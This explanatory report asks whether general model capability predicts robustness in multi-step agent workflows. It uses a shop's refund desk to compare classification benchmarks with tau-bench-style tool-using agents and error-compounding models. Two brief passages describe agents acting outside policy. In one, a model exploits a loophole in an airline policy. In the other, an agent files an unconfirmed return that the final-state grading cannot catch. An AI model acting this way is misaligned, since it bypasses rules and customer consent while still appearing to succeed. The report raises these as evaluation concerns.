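# Does General Capability Make an AI Model Robust Across Long, Multi-Step Work?

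## What is a fixed task, what is a workflow, and what does robustness mean in each?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Some people use it to do one small job repeatedly, such as sorting messages into categories or choosing answers to questions. Others use it to carry out a piece of work from start to finish, which takes many actions and involves software tools and often conversation with a person. Tests of the small, repeated job are cheap and easy to score. It is less clear what we can learn from them about the longer work, or whether a model that is more capable overall is also more dependable there. Both questions matter to anyone who has to choose a model or answer for what it does.

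### The refund desk as a fixed task

Suppose an online shop uses a model to label each incoming message "refund request" or "other", so that refund requests reach the right staff. This is a fixed task because it has one kind of input and a known set of possible answers. Someone at the shop can label a few hundred messages by hand, compare those labels with the model's, and count the errors in a confusion matrix, a table that shows missed refund requests and false alarms separately.

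Real versions of this job have more labels. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer-service queries about banking, each with one of 77 labels. Models were scored by accuracy, the share of queries they labelled correctly. One of the labels is "request_refund", as listed in *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024). Other labels can be very similar to it. In sample messages from *SPILL* (2025), a paper on grouping customer messages by what the customer wants, someone who paid the wrong amount and asks for a refund counts as a refund request, while someone who asks why a purchase went through twice falls under "transaction charged twice".

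BANKING77 is a narrow benchmark, a test made of short, separate questions of one kind, each scored on its own. A thousand multiple-choice chemistry questions would be another. General capability is what a model's scores on many different tests have in common. If models that do well in chemistry also tend to do well in programming and reading comprehension, a statistician can summarize much of that pattern with one number per model. People who call one model "more capable" than another usually mean something like that number.

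### The refund desk as a workflow

If the shop hands over the whole job, the model talks to the customer, looks up the order, applies the policy, issues the refund and updates the record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a model in such a shop, with a second language model playing the customer. The tested model must first confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user ID. It must check that the order has arrived, because the policy allows returns only after delivery. The customer then confirms the order number, the items and where the refund should go, which can only be the original payment method or an existing gift card. The model lists what it is about to do and waits for an explicit yes before it files the return.

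One of the simulated customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. In that case, she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both figures. To complete the task correctly, the model must return only the bottle, refund her credit card, and include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its replies.

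In this report, a workflow is a piece of work that takes several dependent steps, often with tools and replies from a user. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean a vetted procedure that an agent can select instead of improvising one.

A model cannot run this desk by itself, because it produces text and cannot open the order database. The harness does that. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory and carries out its actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the harness sends the model a prompt, executes the action the model chooses, returns the result, and repeats. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) requires this loop and the tools. It also requires the harness to manage how much of the growing history the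 model sees, and to have at least one check or limit that works whether or not the model obeys instructions.

A model and its harness together make an agent. There is no agreed definition of that word, as Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show by setting company definitions side by side: OpenAI stresses that agents complete tasks independently, Anthropic that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. For the refund desk either will do. What matters more in practice is that a workflow score belongs to the pair. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools an agent has, or when its loop stops, while the model stays exactly the same. A shop that hears "this model settles 80% of refund cases" should ask which harness it ran in. (Testers also speak of an evaluation harness, which is separate software that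 sets the tasks and grades the results.)

In a workflow, a step is one action or update by the model, such as looking up an order. A turn is one exchange with the user or the environment, and it may include several steps. For example, Mei Davis sends one message, and the model finds her account, opens her order and replies. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and every run of that task begins from the same starting state. To run her case again, the tester resets the database and uses the same customer with the same goals.

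### What changes between the two desks

The sorter can give two answers, but nobody can list the agent's possible outputs in advance. The agent can write any sentence to the customer. In the τ-bench shop, it can also call any of 15 tools, seven of which change the database, with whatever order numbers and item codes it fills in.

The sorter's mistakes also don't affect which messages it sees next. At the second desk, what the model reads next depends on what it did last. If it opens the wrong order, it will then see the wrong items and prices, and get a puzzled reply from the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that develops the Claude models, gives this as a reason agents are harder to evaluate, because they change their surroundings as they work and their mistakes can spread and compound.

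Each message to the sorter has one right label. Mei Davis's case has one right outcome, but the model can reach it in many acceptable ways. It can ask about payment before or after it opens the order, and it can explain the policy in one message or three. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the database at the end of the run with the correct one, and check that the replies contain the figures she wanted. Even this check can be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor test, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

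Whether an error can be undone depends on the step. If the model enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the shop's software returns an error message and the model can try again. If it files a return for the bottle when the customer also wanted to send back a second item from the same order, it cannot add that item later, because the shop takes only one return per order. Some errors produce no signal. The policy forbids a return that the customer has not confirmed, but the model can file one anyway, and if the items and the payment method happen to be right, the final database looks correct. The sorter cannot take back a label either, but nothing later in its task depends on that label.

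The two jobs also differ in how much information the model begins with. The sorter gets all its information in the message. At the second desk, the customer has part of what the model needs and the database holds the rest, so the model must work out what to ask. According to Yao and colleagues, many earlier tests of agents avoided this difficulty by supplying all the information at the start.

### Robustness at each desk

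Robustness is a fairly simple idea for the sorter. A message that says "pls refund" should get the same label as a polite paragraph making the same request, and error counts should not rise when the Christmas rush changes the mix of messages. Even so, researchers use the term in different ways. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for the EU's AI Act, describes one definition for text classifiers based on how far the wording can change before the label does. It also notes that computer vision researchers have used the word for anything from accuracy on unseen test images to resistance against deliberate attacks.

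Robustness has to cover more for the agent. Workflow robustness is an umbrella term for consistency, tolerance of changed conditions, error repair, and transfer to other kinds of work.

Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline agent that gets the same refund request under the same policy five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice. If customers in the same position get different decisions, the airline may face legal claims as well as complaints. Testers measure consistency by running a task repeatedly and calculating, for instance, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. A consistent agent can still perform badly, for example by refusing every refund.

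Conditions also change from one customer to the next. A tool may time out, or the order database may list its fields in a different sequence or format its dates differently. One customer may say "end my plan" where another says "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues test each of these changes separately. The right outcome stays the same in every case, so an agent that tolerates the change should still reach it.

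Error repair hardly applies to the sorter, because its task ends when it gives a label. The agent that opened the wrong order can notice that no water bottle is on it and look again. Noticing and repairing one's own error before the task ends is called self-correction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses a broader concept, recoverability, which covers whether failures can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained by any means. If a manager cancels the agent's mistaken refund the next morning, the shop has recovered from the error without the agent correcting itself.

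Carry-over is the least precisely defined of the four. An agent that handles refunds well may do badly at rebooking flights or reconciling invoices, and there is no complete list of the kinds of work to test it on. Yet buyers rely on carry-over whenever they give a model one kind of work because it succeeded at another.

Sources define their terms differently, and "robustness" and "reliability" are the two most likely to mislead. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness in the narrow sense of tolerating changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Lassiter and Bent put the two terms at the same level, defining robustness as success under disturbance and reliability as steady performance over time and repetition. *Resource Constraints and Performance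 in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, treats robustness and generalizability as one property, which extends to uses nobody anticipated. A draft standard from the international bodies ISO/IEC notes that an existing one, ISO/IEC 25059, classifies robustness as part of reliability. Readers can usually tell what either word means in a test report by checking whether the testers varied nothing, the conditions, or the kind of work.

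The engineers' definition of reliability is the most exact of these. It is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This is hard to apply to a refund agent, for reasons that Rabanser and colleagues give. Failure is ambiguous, since the agent may refund the right sum without ever checking who the customer is. The range of possible requests is open-ended, and the surrounding software keeps changing. The researchers instead measure observable behaviour and leave the formal probability for later.

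### Three claims that people run together

"Better models are more robust" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The claim about averages is that more capable models complete more workflows. This matters to the shop when it decides whether a stronger model is worth its price. If the stronger model settles 90 cases in a hundred and the cheaper one settles 70, the manager can compare the value of the extra 20 cases with the difference in price.

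The claim about dependability is that more capable models also reach the same outcome more consistently, cope better when a tool fails, and catch more of their own slips. Higher average success rates don't establish this. Suppose two agents each settle 80 cases in a hundred. One always fails on orders that the customer split between two cards, so the manager can send those to a person. The other fails on a different twenty each time, so no such rule will help. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument. In response to the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, they grant that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but argue that models with equal averages below that level can fail in quite different patterns. The objection is stronger at higher success rates. If runs are independent, two runs of a task with an 80% success rate disagree 32% of the time,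 and at 99% they disagree about 2% of the time. At 99%, a shop with 5,000 cases a day would still get 50 wrong, without knowing which ones.

Dependability matters more when no person checks what the agent does. An erratic suggestion about a refund is a nuisance if a member of staff approves each one, but it causes a loss if the money goes out directly. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable working on its own. Someone deciding whether to remove the human check therefore needs evidence of dependability, not just a higher average success rate.

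The claim about benchmarks is that narrow tests fail to show how well a model will do in workflows. If narrow scores do predict workflow success, the shop can choose a model from a published table. Otherwise, it has to spend a good deal of money and effort building a test of its own refund desk, with its own policy, tools and harness, and running every case several times. The claim may also be half true. Accuracy at labelling messages might track how many refund cases a model settles without predicting whether it will settle the same ones tomorrow. A manager who lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised because its model scored well on a test like BANKING77 is assuming that the score predicts both.

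## How is robustness measured on a fixed task, and does a more general model do better there?

Suppose the shop's staff label 10,000 messages by hand to test the refund sorter, and find 500 refund requests among them. The sorter catches 90% of the requests and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500 messages. That gives this confusion matrix:

| | Sorter answers "refund request" | Sorter answers "other" | Total |
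|---|---|---|---|
| Really a refund request | 450 (hits) | 50 (misses) | 500 |
| Really something else | 190 (false alarms) | 9,310 (correct rejections) | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all messages = 9,760 / 10,000 = 97.6%
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 450 / 640 = 70.3%
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 450 / 500 = 90%
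- False-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 190 / 9,500 = 2%

Accuracy is not much help here, because a sorter that answered "other" every time would score 95% without finding a single refund request. Precision matters to the staff who open the flagged messages, since three in ten are about something else. Recall matters to the customers, since 50 who asked for a refund ended up in the wrong queue.

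Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The sorter's F1 is 0.79. When a task has several labels, macro-F1 is the plain average of each label's F1, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Another 10,000 messages from the same inbox would give slightly different counts. The usual 95% margin for recall is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 2.6 points either way. The formula uses 500, the number of true requests, because recall is measured only on those. A shop that labels 1,000 messages will find about 50 requests, so its margin is 8.3 points, too wide to tell a recall of 90% from one of 85%.

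### What the counts do not guarantee

That margin covers only random sampling error. If refund requests fall from 5% of messages to 1%, and the sorter still catches 90% of them and flags 2% of everything else, then in 10,000 messages it catches 90 of the 100 requests and raises 198 false alarms. Precision drops to 90 / 288, or about 31%. Staff who open the flagged messages will reasonably think the sorter has broken, although it hasn't changed and its accuracy has risen slightly, to 97.9%.

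The general formula, with s for the share of messages that are requests, is precision = recall × s / (recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s)). If requests rise to 20% of messages after Christmas, precision increases to 92%. To interpret a published precision figure, readers therefore need to know how common the class was in that test.

The counts also combine all customers, so they don't show whether the sorter does worse for some groups. If 40 of the 500 requests were in Spanish and the sorter caught only 16 of them but 434 of the other 460, the matrix would still show 450 of 500 caught.

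Recall and the false-positive rate can change too when the messages themselves change. Testers check for this by altering inputs whose right label they already know. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and odd spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested, while paraphrases did little harm and sometimes helped. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may have tidied the wording and made the questions easier. A shop testing how its sorter handles messages from real customers would do better to collect real rewordings.

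Whether larger models resist such changes better depends on the measure. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) used 12,600 French inputs across seven types of task, and its alterations included keyboard typos. Larger models kept their accuracy better, but the quality of their probabilities worsened about as much as in smaller models. *LANTERN* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions and instructions and found that even performance was not consistently more robust in larger models. Its most damaging change replaced the correct option with "None of these", which changes the question more than its spelling.

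To measure robustness to new topics or sources, testers train a classifier on one dataset and run it on another. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) did this with classifiers meant to detect machine-written text. One had an F1 of 96.9 (out of 100) on its own dataset and 67.2 on the other. Classifiers trained on the second, harder dataset scored 78 to 83 on the first, close to their scores on their own dataset. So part of the first classifier's 30-point drop probably reflects a harder test, and the drop alone doesn't separate that from the classifier's own weakness.

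To test how the sorter handles later messages, a shop can train it on messages up to June and test it on those from July to December. If the shop splits the whole year at random instead, messages about a product launched in August will probably land in both sets, so the test won't show how the sorter handles a product it hasn't seen before.

### Cut-offs and monitoring

Most classifiers produce a probability, and the shop decides how high it must be before a message counts as a refund request. A lower cut-off means more hits and more false alarms. Suppose a false alarm costs the shop 1 unit and a miss costs 10. If a message has probability p of being a request, flagging it costs (1 − p) on average and leaving it costs 10p, so the cheapest rule is to flag every message with p above 1/11, or about 9%.

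This rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the messages given a probability of 0.3 really are refund requests. Calibration often fails when the inputs change. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar members of familiar categories, which is roughly like a furniture shop starting to get refund requests for concert tickets. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. A cut-off that suited the old data would be wrong for the new data, and a manager watching average confidence would see little sign of the problem.

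Some algorithms estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared them and found that they fail when a category usually comes with an irrelevant feature that the model can use as a shortcut. That could easily happen at the shop. If nearly all its past refund requests came through one web form, the sorter may have learned to identify them by the form's layout, and the accuracy estimate will be least reliable when the form changes.

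The dependable method is to label a fresh random sample by hand every so often. The sample has to include messages that the sorter marked "other", because that is where the misses are. There are only 50 misses among 9,360 messages, so someone who checks 500 should expect to find two or three. False alarms are far easier to monitor, which is one reason a shop may notice falling precision long before falling recall.

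### Accuracy on the line

Image classification gave researchers the first clear answer to whether the model that scores best on familiar data also scores best on shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 204 models in 213 test conditions. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One test used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had gathered by the original procedure. All 78 ordinary models did worse on the new photographs, but their scores on the old ones predicted their scores on the new ones almost perfectly.

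*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern elsewhere, including in satellite images. The researchers trained models on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. Changing the model design, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

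Taori and colleagues drew a useful conclusion from this. Suppose model A falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted test, and model B from 90% to 76%. B has the higher score and A has the smaller drop, so it isn't obvious which to call more robust. Their answer was to compare each model with what its familiar score predicts. They defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the line through the ordinary models. If ordinary models with 80% usually get 68% on the shifted test, A has an effective robustness of +7 points. If those with 90% usually get 79%, B has −3.

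By this measure, most techniques meant to make image models robust did not help with natural changes in the data. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small, such as 2.1 points for one of the better models. A more accurate model on the line will also do better on shifted data, which may be enough for a buyer, but it will do no better than its accuracy predicts.

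The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. On slides of breast-cancer tissue, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the slope can turn negative when the training data has many wrong labels as well as a misleading cue, and the models have memorized the wrong labels.

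Part of this also holds for language models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of more than 6,000 model versions saved during training, where lower loss means a model gives more probability to the right text. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on others along a smooth curve. The choice of training text shifted this curve considerably, but model size barely did, so bigger models were further along the same curve. Lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, though. One model followed the curve closely on a set of science questions while its accuracy never rose above chance.

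The evidence is less consistent for language models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of one task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. Much as Taori and colleagues had done, they subtracted the score predicted from performance on the familiar data. Depending on the model, doing better than predicted on one shifted dataset could go with doing either better or worse than predicted on another. The pattern was no more consistent in larger models. OPT 30B scored 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. These models have at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were fine-tuned on no more than 128 examples, so they are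 very different from the systems of late 2026. Still, the result is a good reason not to call a classifier "robust" after one shifted test.

### Small specialists against large general models

The shop can build its sorter in two main ways. It can fine-tune a small encoder, a model that reads a text and picks a label but cannot write. Or it can describe the labels in a prompt to a large general model without training it, which researchers call zero-shot use.

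Until recently, specialized models won most of these comparisons. Gondara and Sayle (2025), in *Small or Large?*, classified cancer pathology reports and found that small fine-tuned models consistently beat a large zero-shot model, while the large model beat small models that had not been fine-tuned. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a 110-million-parameter encoder for texts about political conflict outperformed DeepSeek V3.2, a model about 6,200 times its size. The researchers describe a negative relation between size and performance, but this isn't evidence that size itself hurts performance, because the top-performing small models had all been trained on the task and the large ones had not.

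In the published tests closest to the refund sorter, which use sets of customer requests, the advantage of training on the task depends on the set. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the task kept their lead on the banking queries of BANKING77, where a fine-tuned encoder scored 95.0%. *DeepOpen* (2026) reports 94.1% on the same set for a specialist model of about 396 million parameters, in the best of three attempts. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, the lead in the first paper's tests was only 0.7 points, with models trained on the set's labels reaching 82.8% and the best model without them reaching 82.1%.

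The "decision models" in that title are new. Several companies released them in September and October 2026. They take a question with a closed list of answers and return a probability for each answer, with no training on the task. OpenAI's version runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general language model. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared three decision models and two general language models with two encoders. The task was to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. These are some of the average macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

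| Model | Fine-tuned on the dataset of the test | Fine-tuned on a different dataset | No training on these datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder "tabularisai", 10 test sets | 0.717 | 0.553 | 0.525 |
| Encoder XLM-EMO, 8 test sets | 0.690 | 0.596 | 0.616 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 10 test sets | – | – | 0.706 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the 8 sets used for XLM-EMO | – | – | 0.680 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 10 test sets | – | – | 0.571 |

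A fine-tuned encoder scores about one point higher than GPT-6 Luna when tested on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, though the test sets are too small to rule out a gap of four or five points. On other datasets, the encoder's score drops by 16.3 or 9.5 points, which puts Luna ahead by 15 or 8.5. XLM-EMO did slightly worse after fine-tuning on a dataset other than the one it was tested on than it did with no fine-tuning.

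The averages are a poor guide to results on any single task. On GoEmotions, with nearly 25,000 training texts, the encoders beat the best zero-shot systems by 17 to 22 points. On a German dataset with about 1,400 training texts, the zero-shot systems beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points. For a dataset outside the study, Piccolo and colleagues estimate that either approach could plausibly win by around 20 points.

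In the same experiment, rewording the question made the scores of Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, vary with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 1.3 for Luna. A model can be this steady without Luna's greater general ability. A decision model built on the same two-billion-parameter base as Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.669 and varied by only 1.2 points. Training for this kind of question produced most of the gain in accuracy and all of the gain in steadiness.

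### When each one wins

A general model compares best with specialised methods when a task has few labels. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the method in each of 24 published papers with a decision model called Jev, keeping the papers' own test data and scoring. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, including 5 of the 6 with two labels but none of the 5 with more than 300. Where the published method had learned from the dataset's own labels, Jev matched it on 4 of 38 test sets. The researchers chose many of the papers because their tasks looked hard, so Jev would match or beat the published method more often in an ordinary sample.

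The most common reason for a shortfall was a rule that the annotators followed but the label's name did not state. In one set of hateful posts, "Incitement to Violence" also covered posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the name literally and used the label for 85 posts, while the annotators used it for 150. The refund sorter has the same problem on a small scale. A customer who asks why a purchase went through twice may or may not count as requesting a refund. The shop's staff have a usual way of labeling such messages, and a fine-tuned sorter can learn it from their labels.

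Writing such rules into the prompt improved results by only 2.5 points on average. Labels helped much more. With 500 training labels and a further set for checking, an automatic search for better questions closed 72% of the gap between Jev and the published methods, at a typical cost of $1.66. With the same labels, a fine-tuned encoder closed 59% of the gap, and a fine-tuned general model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. Fine-tuning the general model took about an hour on one high-end processor. It beat the encoder on 9 of 13 tasks and lost on none. So when both are fine-tuned on the same few hundred examples, the more general model usually does better.

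Tuning helps less, however, when the data change. *MoVa* (2025), a study of recognizing moral values in text, found that a tuned GPT-4o-mini generalized to new kinds of text better than a small encoder, but did not consistently beat a well-written prompt. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), the tuned model outscored the frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the paper's own benchmark, but by only 7.4 points on real documents from outside it.

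In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) tested how well models recognized posts from an anxiety forum before and after deleting the word "anxiety" and its close relatives, which appear in 69% of those posts. A fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model fell from an F1 of 0.812 to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna, with no training on the task, fell from 0.806 to 0.720. Some loss is reasonable because the deleted words are real evidence, but the fine-tuned model relied on them more heavily and lost nearly three times as much as Luna. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference, because two fine-tuned encoders lost only 13 points.

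A general model can also give an answer that isn't on the list, which an encoder cannot do. GPT-5.6 Luna did this on 15% of the posts and Claude Sonnet 5 on none. In the security tests, GPT-5 made up category names. A decision model largely removes the problem because it only chooses among the options.

Cost used to be the deciding argument for a fine-tuned encoder. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The encoders did as well or better, cost a tenth to a hundredth as much, and were faster by a similar factor. By November, Piccolo and colleagues were paying about two US cents per thousand requests for GPT-6 Luna or a decision model. At that price the shop's 10,000 messages cost 20 cents, and the staff time to label training data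 matters far more. Control is now a better argument for the encoder. Valdes Gonzalez points out that an encoder's owner can store a version and go back to it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model at any time. Answers can vary even without an update. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed.

A prompt is the sensible first thing to try for the refund sorter, with a few hundred hand-labelled messages to check it and perhaps tune it later. The shop can't learn much about the refund desk from these sorting results. An encoder that beats GPT-6 Luna at labelling cannot look up an order or write to a customer, so its advantage can't carry over to that job. (Training a small model on whole workflows is a different exercise.) Luna may lose on BANKING77 because it draws the line between two similar labels in a different place from the annotators,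 which has little to do with whether it will wait for the customer's approval before filing a return. The sorting tests also never require a model to act on its own earlier answer.

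## How do small errors add up over a long task, and what does self-correction change?

At the refund desk, nearly every step depends on an earlier one. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, one step doesn't affect the odds of the next, and one wrong step makes the whole job fail. The agent's chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and its chance of getting through n steps is p^n. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a ten-step refund case 90.4% of the time. A job of 100 steps, such as matching a month of refunds to the bank statement, will succeed 36.6% of the time.

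Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest job the agent can finish that often:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Length finished 80% of the time | Length finished 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

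*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one. Yet each improvement makes the job a model can finish about ten times longer, because it cuts errors to a tenth. A buyer who sees 99.0 and 99.9 in a published table could easily think the two models are equally good.

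Narrow tests are also too coarse to measure such differences. If a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 0.6 points. By the formula, that range corresponds to a 50% length of 43 to 180 steps.

### Adding repair

Agents can fix some of their mistakes. Suppose the agent repairs each error with probability r before it does any harm. A step then fails for good only if the agent gets it wrong and doesn't repair it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The agent finishes n steps with probability

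[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

Under this formula, a model that makes more errors can finish more jobs:

| | Right first time | Errors repaired | Lasting errors per step | 100 steps without repair | 100 steps with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 36.6% | 60.6% |
| Self-correcting model | 98% | 90% | 0.2% | 13.3% | 81.9% |

The more accurate model would score higher on a test that marks only first answers, because it makes half as many errors. But these numbers are invented, and experiments are needed to measure how often real models correct their mistakes.

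An agent that rechecks its work may also spoil steps that were right. If the self-correcting model does this to 0.5% of its correct steps, its success rate over 100 steps drops from 81.9% to 50.0%, below the accurate model's. Like sorting the refund messages, spotting one's own errors can produce both misses and false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms can do a lot of damage here because correct steps outnumber errors by 49 to 1.

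### Steps that differ

The repair formula assumes that the agent can undo any error it notices. In the τ-bench shop it often can't, since a return filed with an item missing uses up the only return the order allows. Suppose that some of the 100 steps are irreversible, so r is zero for them. With ten such steps, the self-correcting model still leads by 68.2% to 57.6%. It falls behind once 23 steps are irreversible, and with 30 it trails by 47.4% to 52.1%. So the model that is better at looking things up may be worse at moving money, where more of the steps are irreversible. If the shop can have a person check only a few steps, it should choose the irreversible ones.

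Steps also differ in difficulty. The chance of finishing is then the product of the separate probabilities, and one hard step can lower it more than all the others combined. Suppose 99 steps are 99.9% reliable and one, perhaps deciding whether the policy covers an odd case, succeeds half the time. If every step had the average reliability of 99.4%, the success rate would be 54.8%. The actual rate is 45.3%, and making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise it only to 50%. A narrow test made of typical steps would miss the step that causes most of the failures.

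Errors may also cluster in certain runs, in which case the same number of errors spoils fewer runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs are perfect and the other half have 98% accuracy per step, perhaps because the agent misread the policy at the start. The average accuracy per step is still 99%, but the agent finishes 100 steps 56.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% if the errors were spread evenly across runs.

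One error can also make the next more likely. This matters when the agent could still have repaired the damage, or when the work is useful despite a few mistakes. If a single error is enough to fail the task, further errors don't change the outcome.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed how badly errors can compound in programs that learn by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from a good driver mostly sees the road from the middle of the lane. If it drifts to the edge, it faces a view it rarely saw in training and may steer even worse. Suppose it errs with probability ε in situations the expert would meet, and in the worst case gets every later step wrong once it has left them. An early mistake then ruins nearly the whole task, and the expected number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length, T.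 Ross and Bagnell's upper bound is εT², whereas independent errors would add up to εT.

With ε at 0.1%, independent errors would spoil an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step job and 0.2 in a 200-step job. In the worst case, the figures are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by training the program on situations that its own actions lead to. If the program can also recover from any single mistake after a limited number of spoiled steps, the total grows only in proportion to T.

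Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, so they could have the same weakness. Much of their later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and the behavior that earned a reward is strengthened. Sinha and colleagues note that this can teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues looked for this weakness with a task so simple that neither poor planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The researchers recorded how many attempts were still free of mistakes after each turn, as well as turn accuracy, or how often a model updated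 the total correctly even if the total was already wrong.

The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly if it were right about 95.5% of the time per turn, so the near-perfect first-turn results were a much too optimistic guide to later performance. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although most had been about equally accurate on the first turn.

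Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To separate the effects of the conversation's length and the mistakes in it, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but the loss was smaller in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect.

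Errors in the history had a separate effect. The more of them there were, the worse the models did at turn 100, even the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and in their tests it affected larger models more. They suggest that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including patterns of errors.

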